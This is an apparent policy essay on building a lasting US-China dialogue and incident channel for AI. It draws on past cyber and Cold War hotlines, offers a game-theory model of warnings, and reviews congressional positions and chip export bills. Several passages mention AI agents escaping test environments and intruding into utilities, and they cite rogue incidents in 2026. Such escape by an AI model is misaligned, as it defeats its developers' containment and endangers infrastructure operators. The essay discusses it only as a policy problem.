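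They also agreed on a new dialogue about cybercrime. According to the list of outcomes published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ministers would lead the dialogue and meet by the end of 2015, then twice a year. They would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help, and the two sides would use a hotline to handle problems with those requests. The two governments have published nothing as detailed about the SI Dialogue.

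The cybercrime dialogue had met three times by December 2016, when the two sides planned another round in China for 2017, according to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016). A separate expert group on how states should behave in computer networks met only once. After the American administration changed, Trump and Xi replaced the cybercrime dialogue with a broader one that also covered drugs, fugitives and deportations. At its first meeting, on 4 October 2017, officials kept the hotline and said they would consider working together on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017). They hoped to meet again in 2018, but no second meeting seems to have followed.

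By then, the trade war had begun. In the spring of 2018, the US Trade Representative accused China of breaking the 2015 promise, in a report that helped justify new tariffs. That July, the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might pursue further dialogue, as Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*.

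It is hard to say whether the 2015 promise changed anything while it lasted. The security company FireEye counted 60 break-ins in February 2013 by the China-based groups it followed, and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had started before the agreement, and the hackers may have become better at hiding. Segal offers two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. Beijing may have been moving the work from the army to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security anyway, in which case it gave up very little. Or it may have kept its promise until American tariffs and investment restrictions left it with little to gain from doing so. The second explanation is more hopeful for AI talks, but it also means the agreement could last only until the rest of the relationship deteriorated.

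In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan as Speaker of the House, the chamber where Walkinshaw now serves. Beijing responded by cutting several channels with the United States, most of which had nothing to do with Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) lists eight measures. China cancelled talks between military commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings about safety at sea. It suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, deportations, criminal cases and transnational crime. The safety meetings existed to prevent accidents between ships and aircraft, and China cancelled them just when its exercises around Taiwan made accidents more likely. The military talks did not resume until after Joe Biden met Xi in November 2023.

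The list did not include the telephone link between the two defence ministries. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin used the link to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined to answer. The Chinese defence ministry explained that the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

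Nuclear talks went no better. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but in July 2024 China put off another round because the United States was still selling weapons to Taiwan, according to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024).

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold it. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In separate statements afterwards, the US objected to China's "misuse of AI" and China objected to Washington's "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*,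 2024).

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the failure partly to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign policy officials. But according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. China evidently could have held a technical discussion, so its delegates' instructions probably mattered more than their expertise.

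Seth Center, who led the State Department's part of the delegation, broadly agrees. In a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said the Chinese officials were courteous but chose to seek geopolitical advantage. He also thought conditions had improved since then, because more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and China has several capable models of its own, which gives its leaders confidence.

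The Geneva talks led to an agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls this a significant breakthrough. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. The two governments did not return to the subject seriously until the spring of 2026.

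Both governments have let channels lapse. China broke off the cyber group, the military talks and the nuclear talks in protest, but the AI talks ended mainly because a new American president's advisers didn't want them. A permanent dialogue would have to survive American elections as well as crises over Taiwan.

### What lasted between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much, but some of their channels lasted for decades. The best known is the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive and be decoded and translated. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and the link was working by the end of August.

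The hotline carried typed text, which left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters. An annex to the memorandum specified the cable's route, a backup radio circuit and the machines each side would supply to the other. Operators sent test messages every hour. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft crossing the eastern Mediterranean were going to help a US ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the aircraft were joining the war. An alert about a rogue AI agent would have much the same purpose.

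The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other closely enough to collide, and their crews sometimes pointed guns at each other or shone searchlights at the other ship's bridge. The two navies agreed on rules against this, signals for ships to use near each other, and a way to report accidents through naval attachés. The agreement renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice, and officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents since the last meeting. They kept the agreement going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. A Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany disrupted the 1985 review, but the agreement stayed in force and continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

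Washington and Moscow created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to handle suspected violations of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each side appointed a commissioner with a permanent staff, and the two delegations met in private at least twice a year. If American satellites photographed an apparent violation, the American commissioner could ask about it before Washington accused Moscow in public. The commission could not settle every dispute. American officials complained for years about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and Moscow admitted only in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. But the commission continued to meet during the dispute, and it ended only when George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

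All three channels had narrow subjects. Operators, naval officers and arms control specialists ran them, dealt with the same problems as their counterparts, and had regular work even in quiet years. The agreements continued by default, so a president angry about Afghanistan would have had to decide to end them. The SI Dialogue has no such default, and a president angry about chips can end it by never scheduling the next session.

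The comparison has limits because the Soviet navy sailed all over the world and ran the same risk of collisions as the American one, whereas the Chinese military has long suspected that safety rules mainly make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. The US-China maritime safety agreement of 1998 was loosely modelled on the one with Moscow, but it mostly committed the two sides to hold meetings, and China cancelled those, among others, in 2022. Rogue AI agents may be closer to the Soviet case, because both countries have many developers and many exposed networks, and either could be responsible for an incident.

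### How far the talks depend on Trump and Xi

The present talks have few of these features. They came out of three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 and depend largely on the two leaders' friendliness. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. That reassurance covers only their time in office, and Trump has only two years left.

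The report describes Trump and Xi as relying on their personal rapport while their governments fight over chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" because Chinese officials see other parts of the administration as the source of the latest restrictions. The two governments need to extend the trade truce by 10 January 2027, a week after the new Congress convenes. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year but did not expect summits to change the relationship much.

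The negotiators are no more certain to stay in office than the leaders. Trump can dismiss Scott Bessent at any time. He Lifeng is already past the age at which senior Chinese officials have usually retired, and the Party will choose a new leadership at its congress in 2027. By early 2029, Xi could easily be the only one of the four still in office.

*US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which Bill Bishop of the newsletter Sinocism drafted with the AI model Astra, sets out a more durable arrangement. It calls for quarterly meetings in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups that continue between them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate much of the technical work. The working groups are the best part of the plan because they would give specialists a reason to stay in touch when ministers are not speaking. But Bishop would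 have Scott Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue. It would last longer if the two governments assigned the job to offices, so that each new officeholder took it over.

### An illustration of why duration matters

Whether a government warns a rival today depends partly on whether it expects to need a warning from that rival later. A small game theory model illustrates this, using invented numbers rather than estimates of the real relationship.

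Suppose the two governments deal with each other in rounds. In each round, each side learns of an incident on its own territory that threatens the other and decides whether to send a warning. A warning harms the sender by an amount c, through embarrassment and whatever it reveals about the sender's AI. It also lets the receiver avoid an amount of damage h, which is larger than c.

If there is only one round, neither side warns, because staying silent avoids c whatever the other side does. Both would be better off if both warned, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

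Now suppose that after each round there is a chance p of another, and that if one side notices a withheld warning, both stop cooperating for good. Two governments that always warn each other gain h − c in every round, which adds up to an expected total of (h − c)/(1 − p). A government that stays silent once gains h in that round, because it still receives the other's warning, and nothing afterwards. Warning therefore pays if (h − c)/(1 − p) is at least h, which simplifies to:

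p ≥ c/h

If a warning harms the sender by 2 units and prevents 10 units of harm, it is worth giving as long as the chance of another round is at least 0.2. Even a shaky dialogue would meet that threshold. If the warning harms the sender by 8 units because it reveals something valuable about a model, the chance has to be at least 0.8. A dialogue that may not survive the next quarrel would probably fall short, so the government would keep quiet about the incidents that reveal the most.

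The calculation assumes that the other side always notices a withheld warning, which is far too optimistic for AI incidents. A utility may never detect an intrusion, or may detect it without learning where the agent came from. If q is the chance that the other side notices, warning pays only if:

p ≥ c/(c + q(h − c))

With h = 10, the minimum chance of another round is then as follows:

| Chance that the other side notices (q) | Cheap warning (c = 2) | Costly warning (c = 8) |
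|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

If only one withheld warning in ten is discovered, even the warning that reveals little is worth giving only if the dialogue is fairly likely to continue, and the one that reveals more is worth giving only if the dialogue is nearly certain to continue. A longer dialogue can't make up for incidents that nobody can trace. Better records of what agents do would help as much as more meetings, and so would a short, confidential form of alert, which would lower c by revealing less.

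Each round in the model is one incident, however much time passes between incidents. Suppose the dialogue has a 70% chance of surviving any given year. If serious incidents come two years apart, the chance that it lasts from one to the next is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If the two sides also exchange alerts about smaller incidents, and one occurs every three months, the chance rises to about 0.91. This is an argument for a fairly low alert threshold, as Paul Triolo's suggestion would set, because the two sides would soon need each other again.

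A known end date weakens a dialogue more than an uncertain one. If both governments were sure that the dialogue would stop when Trump leaves office in January 2029, neither would have a reason to send a warning against its immediate interests that month. Each could foresee this, so each would have less reason to send one the month before, and so on back to the present. Real governments don't reason this mechanically, but officials do tend to stop putting effort into a channel when they expect the next administration to drop it.

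The model also leaves too little room for mistakes. A government can't warn of an incident its companies haven't yet noticed, but the other side can't tell its silence from a withheld warning. If each side ended cooperation at the first such lapse, cooperation would soon end by accident. The two governments would need somewhere to ask about a suspicious silence before punishing it, as the Americans and Soviets had in their commission.

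### What Congress can write into law

Congress can make it harder for the American side of a dialogue to lapse, as it did in 2025. The president conducts negotiations for the United States, and the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) that Congress cannot do so itself. An American law also cannot make Chinese officials attend, answer truthfully or pick up the telephone.

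A permanent dialogue could start with an office established by law, with its own budget and a few engineers who know their Chinese counterparts. The State Department's cyber diplomacy office existed for years only because secretaries of state wanted it, and in 2017 Rex Tillerson folded it into an economic bureau. Congress wrote a successor into law at the end of 2022. A secretary hostile to the AI dialogue could still leave its office's posts empty, but would have to explain that to the congressional committees that fund them.

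Congress could also require an annual report on the AI dialogue. The Pentagon publishes one on China's military because Congress required it in the defence bill for fiscal year 2000. The new report could state when the two sides last met and last tested the incident channel, who staffs the channel, and how many alerts each side sent, with sensitive details in a classified annex. Lawmakers would then know within a year if the channel had stopped working.

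No law appears to require AI talks with China. When 29 House Democrats called for a sustained dialogue in September, the administration was free to ignore their request. The annual defence bill is the obvious place for a requirement, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961. The bill could direct the president to seek regular talks and name the agencies that should take part.

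Presidents sometimes ignore laws on diplomacy too. In the defence bill for fiscal year 2020, Congress required the administration to give 120 days' notice before announcing a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The Trump administration announced the withdrawal in May 2020 without giving that notice, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A president who didn't want to talk to Beijing could make the same argument about a law requiring talks.

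The main legal forms differ in how much work they take and how easily a later president could undo them:

| Form | What it needs on the American side | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint announcement, like the SI Dialogue | The president's agreement | Stop scheduling meetings |
| Executive agreement, like the hotline or Incidents at Sea | The signature of the president or an authorised official | Give notice under the agreement's terms, or stop observing it |
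| Law creating an office or requiring reports | A majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto | Neglect it; only Congress can repeal it |
| Treaty, like the one on missile defences | Approval by two-thirds of the senators voting, then ratification by the president | Give notice of withdrawal, as Bush did |

A treaty would not necessarily make the dialogue more permanent. Washington's hotline and naval agreement with Moscow never went to the Senate as treaties, yet both outlasted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which did. Regular use seems to have protected them better than treaty status protected the missile treaty. For AI incidents, an executive agreement that renews itself, with a law to fund the American staff, would probably be enough. The agreement would mostly set out how two duty officers reach each other, and it would avoid a long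 Senate fight for the 67 votes a treaty needs.

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress has found it much easier to stop contact with China than to require it. The clearest case is the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorises the work. Congress first enacted it in a spending law in April 2011 and has renewed it in later ones. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman it is named after, was worried about espionage, human rights and the transfer of technology to the Chinese military.

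The current form makes an exception if NASA certifies to Congress 30 days beforehand that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no Chinese official directly implicated in human rights abuses. In 2021, the two countries' space agencies exchanged data on their spacecraft's orbits around Mars to avoid a collision. Officials could therefore share basic safety information even under one of the strictest limits on contact that Congress has written. But they had to fit each contact into the exception, and a 30-day wait would be too long to help when an AI agent is already inside a waterworks.

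The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would do much of the AI dialogue's technical work under Bishop's proposal. In May 2011, weeks after the first version became law, the office's director, John Holdren, met Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department concluded that Congress could not constitutionally forbid such diplomacy, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. If Congress wants the office in a permanent AI dialogue, it should exempt the dialogue from the amendment. Any exemption should let officials send an urgent alert first and notify Congress afterwards.

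The amendment has lasted partly because a ban needs no cooperation from Beijing, and partly because members of Congress can renew it by leaving its paragraph in the next spending bill. Supporters of a dialogue could use the same method, with a paragraph that funds the American office every year unless someone removes it.

### Ritual meetings and talks as a bargaining chip

A permanent dialogue could easily become a ritual. From 2009 to 2016, American and Chinese officials held eight large annual meetings of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, on topics ranging from currencies to wildlife. The South China Morning Post's *US-China economic talks 'infinitely far away' with 'emphasis on competition over cooperation'* says such high-level mechanisms are widely seen as having produced no significant outcomes, though it credits the two sides with a hotline in 2013 and a Chinese commitment on exchange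 rates in 2015. Kimmel recalls past talks that turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

Still, dull work at a lower level can be worth more than it looks. After the 2015 cyber agreement, the two sides took almost nine months to set up an email address for exchanging information, and people mocked them for it. By January 2017, according to Chinese participants quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), they had used it to handle more than 2,000 incidents, mostly networks of hijacked computers, counterfeit websites and software flaws. The count comes from one side and covers mostly minor cases, but it is the best evidence that American and Chinese officials can exchange technical warnings routinely while their governments accuse each other of spying. Congress would learn more about an AI dialogue from the number of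 alerts and tests each year than from how many ministers attend.

The more serious objection is that Beijing could use a permanent dialogue as leverage by threatening to suspend it. Segal found that Washington had wanted cyber talks more than Beijing did, so China used them for bargaining, offering or withdrawing them depending on the state of the relationship. The more loudly American politicians call an AI dialogue indispensable, the more Beijing could demand for attending it. The Carnegie Endowment says Washington should refuse to make concessions on chips in exchange for talks in 2026, as it did in 2024. In the model, each threat to suspend the talks also lowers the chance of another round, which weakens both sides' reasons to warn each other now.

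Separating the alerts from the dialogue would help, though it would not solve the problem completely. A meeting needs two willing governments, and Wei could prevent a telephone conversation by refusing the call, but a written alert with a server address and a time only needs someone to read it. If Beijing refused to open American alerts during a quarrel over Taiwan, Chinese utilities would suffer first, so refusing would be a poor way to punish Washington. Either government could still hurt the other by refusing to send alerts, and no design can prevent that.

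The two governments could agree that either may postpone ministerial meetings, but that technical staff will keep the incident channel open and test it every day. Under that rule, Washington could not close the channel to punish China for another hacking campaign like Volt Typhoon. Neither side could be certain that the other would comply in a crisis, but each would know within a day if the other had stopped answering the tests.

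## Where Congress stands on talking to China about AI

On 18 September 2026, seven weeks before Walkinshaw spoke, 29 House Democrats asked for much the same thing in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California. Walkinshaw is not on the list of signers in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

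### The September letters

The House Democrats wanted the administration to pursue four aims:

1. Shared standards and red lines for AI safety.

2. A standing crisis channel, for coordinating in an AI emergency and for reporting "anomalous events".

3. Action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties.

4. Talks between American and Chinese researchers about AI safety.

Six days later, Trump and Xi announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The signers can take little credit for the dialogue, because the two leaders had already agreed on the idea in May. Neither government has announced any red lines or a programme for researchers.

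The House Democrats' words "sustained" and "standing" come close to Walkinshaw's "permanent", but their reasons differ from his. They warned that AI could help someone create a deadly pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and that people in one country could misuse models trained in another. These are mostly dangers from people using AI, whereas Walkinshaw spoke of agents that nobody directs. A channel for anomalous events would cover his case too. The House Democrats also explained how talks would help, saying the two countries had "no reliable means to inform one another" of risks. Walkinshaw did not explain this in his quoted remark.

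His absence from the list is not evidence that he disagreed. Most House Democrats didn't sign, including Ro Khanna, who wants a binding treaty with China.

On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland went further and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. They wrote that recent "safety incidents" showed how the unregulated testing and release of AI models threatened infrastructure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. This concern is closer to Walkinshaw's than anything in the excerpt the House Democrats published. But the senators also wanted technical means of verifying each side's compliance, and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). A pause would be of very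 little use without such verification, though a dialogue could start without it.

### Democrats who would start at home, and Democrats who distrust Beijing

Some Democrats want to deal with American companies first. The day after the midterms, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the party's "Day 1" agenda had to be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on "artificial superintelligence". Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reposted this on 5 November with the word "Yes!", MeriTalk reports. Walkinshaw called for talks the same day.

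Ansari and Casar both signed the September letter, so they evidently don't see a pause as a substitute for talking to China. The two policies may even depend on each other. The obvious objection to an American pause is that Chinese companies would use it to catch up, which Ansari didn't address in the words MeriTalk quotes. A mutual pause would answer that objection, but only talks could produce one. Similarly, Van Hollen and the other senators wanted Congress and the companies to continue with domestic safeguards while the governments negotiated. In May, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had proposed limited AI cooperation with China, according to MeriTalk.

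The clearest doubts on record about AI talks come from a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, he told Semafor's *Debatable* that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. Semafor concluded that the debate does not divide neatly by party, and the rest of the record supports this.

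Many Democrats have also attacked Trump's summits, which is different from opposing talks with China. In May, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called dialogue with China important but accused Trump of gaining nothing from his meeting with Xi. In September, at least 19 Democratic senators said the White House summit had put pageantry before substance on AI and other subjects, and criticised Trump for loosening limits on chip sales, according to Reuters' *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance*. Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois signed both the May statement and the September request for an AI agreement, so they still wanted Trump to negotiate despite objecting to how he did it.

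### Republicans on talks

No Republican signed either letter, but several have spoken in favour of contact. James Lankford of Oklahoma gave the most direct endorsement of AI talks, telling Semafor that the two countries needed "some kind of international agreement" on parameters for AI and that China would face threats to its culture just as the United States would. Walkinshaw made a similar argument about waterworks, saying that China also has something to lose.

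Steve Daines of Montana praised the September summit, calling the relationship "too big to fail" and noting that Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed AI directly. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* reports that Daines also said the United States had to keep leading in AI. His remarks support engagement in general more than any particular AI channel.

Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has set out when he thinks such talks are worth having. His letter of 13 May to Bessent, Rubio and three other officials, published in his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), discussed the new dangers raised by Anthropic's Mythos model. Banks expected China to break its commitments and thought compliance on AI would be harder to monitor than compliance with nuclear agreements, which adversaries had often violated anyway. But the copy published as Banks's *AI Next Steps Letter*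 (2026) also contains a "simple test" for exceptions. If security concerns would justify a policy for the United States alone, even if China might cheat, then it is worth asking China to adopt the same policy.

By this test, many of the measures that could protect a waterworks are suitable for talks. The United States benefits from sealing its test environments and requiring companies to report escaped agents, whatever China does. A warning to Beijing probably passes too, if it reveals little. A pause on advanced AI would fail the test for anyone who thinks, as Banks does, that the United States is in a race it has to win. So a Republican who expects China to cheat could still support much of Walkinshaw's proposal.

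Other prominent Republicans have said a lot about China and AI without saying whether the two governments should discuss AI. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said on 15 November that Trump was right to discuss nuclear risks with Xi and Vladimir Putin. He then turned to chips, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), and expressed no view on AI talks. Bennett (2026) reported in *Dems express ‘points of anxiety’ over Trump’s summit with Putin and Xi* that Rick Scott of Florida called Xi and Putin "a bunch of liars" but was glad that Trump was trying. Scott was talking about the Shenzhen summit and nuclear stockpiles, so his remarks don't show whether he supports an AI dialogue.

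No Republican in Congress appears to have rejected the AI talks outright, perhaps partly out of loyalty to Trump, who agreed to them. Republicans might be more critical if a Democratic president inherited the dialogue in 2029, so the lack of outright opposition now is weak evidence that they support it.

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino of New York, the Homeland Security chairman, have focused on competing with China. On 20 November, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, they asked him to give American companies access to federal computing resources so they could produce cheaper open-weight models, and to have government agencies use those models. They argued that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans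 urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

Their proposal might win customers back from Chinese developers, but it would do little about rogue agents, because American open-weight models would be as hard to trace as Chinese ones. If one got into a utility in China, the US government couldn't say who was responsible.

### Whether a lead protects better than talks

Bessent told CNBC in May that staying ahead of China was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, China negotiates because it is behind, and would soon stop if the US let its lead shrink.

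The history of the talks doesn't fit this very well, since the American lead was probably larger in May 2024, when the Geneva talks failed. If Seth Center is right that China's progress has made talks easier, Beijing may have resumed them because it has more to protect and more to be held responsible for. Xi may also want calmer relations with Trump.

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, has made a more practical case for an American lead. In July, he led members of the Homeland Security and China committees in a war game in which an AI agent simulated Chinese attacks on railways, ports and utilities. McCaul concluded that the United States needed "a decisive American lead in the AI race" and should use AI to defend its infrastructure, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). His argument is plausible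 because if American models find a flaw in a pump controller first, the manufacturer can issue a fix before Chinese hackers know about it.

How much protection this gives depends on the size of the lead, and American estimates vary. Trump said in September that the lead was at least a year. A Commerce Department analysis put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, Axios' *AI+ Government* reports. McCaul himself put China only three to five months behind. Small water utilities often can't fix a software flaw in that time, though large software companies can.

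The American lead in AI also offers the least protection against the danger Walkinshaw described, because an agent that escapes from an American test environment is a product of that lead. Most of the known rogue incidents of 2026 involved models from the leading American companies. Being ahead therefore makes it more likely that the next serious accident will be American and that Washington will have to explain it to another country. McCaul described a deliberate Chinese attack during a crisis over Taiwan. Better American defences are the right response to that, and a dialogue about accidents would hardly help.

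Most of the disagreement arises because people mean different kinds of talks. The two countries can exchange warnings and advice on isolating tests while each tries to build the better model. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think talks may even help the United States compete. A mutual pause is much harder to combine with a race. It might suit the leader, who would stop while ahead, but the country behind would find it unattractive for the same reason. If Washington widened its lead during the negotiations, Beijing would have even less reason to agree.

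Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has backed both diplomacy and restrictions. She signed Van Hollen's request for an agreement with China and also introduced a bill with Banks to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, made a broader case for engaging China a year before Walkinshaw spoke. In September 2025, he took Khanna, Democrat Chrissy Houlahan and Republican Michael Baumgartner to Beijing and Shanghai on the first House delegation to China since 2019. He said afterwards that Washington was full of plans to beat China and needed one "for coexisting with China", according to CSIS's *Rep. Adam Smith on Engaging China* (2025). Smith also complained of Chinese spying and theft, and said the aim should be to get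 them "within reasonable parameters", because they would never stop entirely.

### Chip restrictions and the defence bill

Chips are where Congress and the administration have acted. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries also need a licence, with exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

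In the same rule, the department formally withdrew a Biden-era regulation it had already decided not to enforce, removing a control on exporting the weights of advanced models. This is an odd result for someone worried about stray agents, because the government dropped that control while tightening control over the hardware used to train models.

Members of both parties want to put chip limits into law. They gained support in November from a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the push that followed to attach several bills to the annual defence bill. Three had made it into the negotiated package by early December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves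 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, and stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Tighten limits on chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying American controls to foreign companies |

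On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the bills to the package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The bills have now passed the stage at which Nvidia and the White House got a weaker chip measure removed last year, but Congress still has to pass the package and Trump has to sign it. Eastland reports that the Overwatch ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described an updated version a few days earlier as permanent.

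The sales ban would not by itself settle Walkinshaw's complaint from March, which was about exports of the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell. The Overwatch Act might still cover those exports by letting Congress block export licences much as it can block arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The same commentary gives the best argument against the bills, which is that shutting Nvidia out would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market where it could grow and improve.

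If the bills put the limits into law, Bessent couldn't trade them away for a promise about rogue agents, and Beijing would have less reason to ask. That would help keep the talks focused on safety. But American negotiators would also have less to offer, and China might stop attending if it mainly comes in the hope of getting chips. Which effect is larger depends on how much the Chinese leadership fears losing control of AI.

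Moolenaar told CBS that companies need certainty, and that "continuity between administrations" requires acts of Congress. Bessent had said that the administration already had the powers it needed. An advocate of permanent talks could make nearly the same argument as Moolenaar, since a dialogue that depends on one president's wishes is as easy to drop as a chip rule. But nobody appears to have used this defence bill to make AI talks more durable, and coverage of the package mentions no such provision.

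### What the next Congress could pass

When the 120th Congress convenes in January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to their 44, by Lau and colleagues' count. They will still need Republican votes to pass most bills. Opponents can use the filibuster to hold up most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to move on, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives if everyone votes.

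A modest bill on the dialogue, with money for a small office and a yearly report, might get 60 votes in the Senate. Lankford has endorsed talks, and Banks could support a narrow version that meets his own test. Blumenthal's doubts suggest that Democrats couldn't count on every vote in their own party. Trump is less likely to veto such a bill than one regulating AI, because the dialogue is his own, but he might still reject one that set the timing or topics of the talks.

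The annual defence bill is again the most likely vehicle. The National Law Review expects many AI proposals to fail before the 2028 elections unless they have bipartisan support or are attached to a must-pass bill. If Smith, who advocates coexistence with China, becomes chairman of the Armed Services Committee, he will oversee the House's first draft of next year's defence bill. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who signed the Van Hollen letter, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

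Democrats are more likely to begin with laws for American companies. Cantwell wants mandatory incident reports and independent audits before companies release models. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is revising her FRONTIER Act to expand safety-incident reporting, though Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not accepted the changes. A reporting law would help the incident channel more than another statement in favour of diplomacy.

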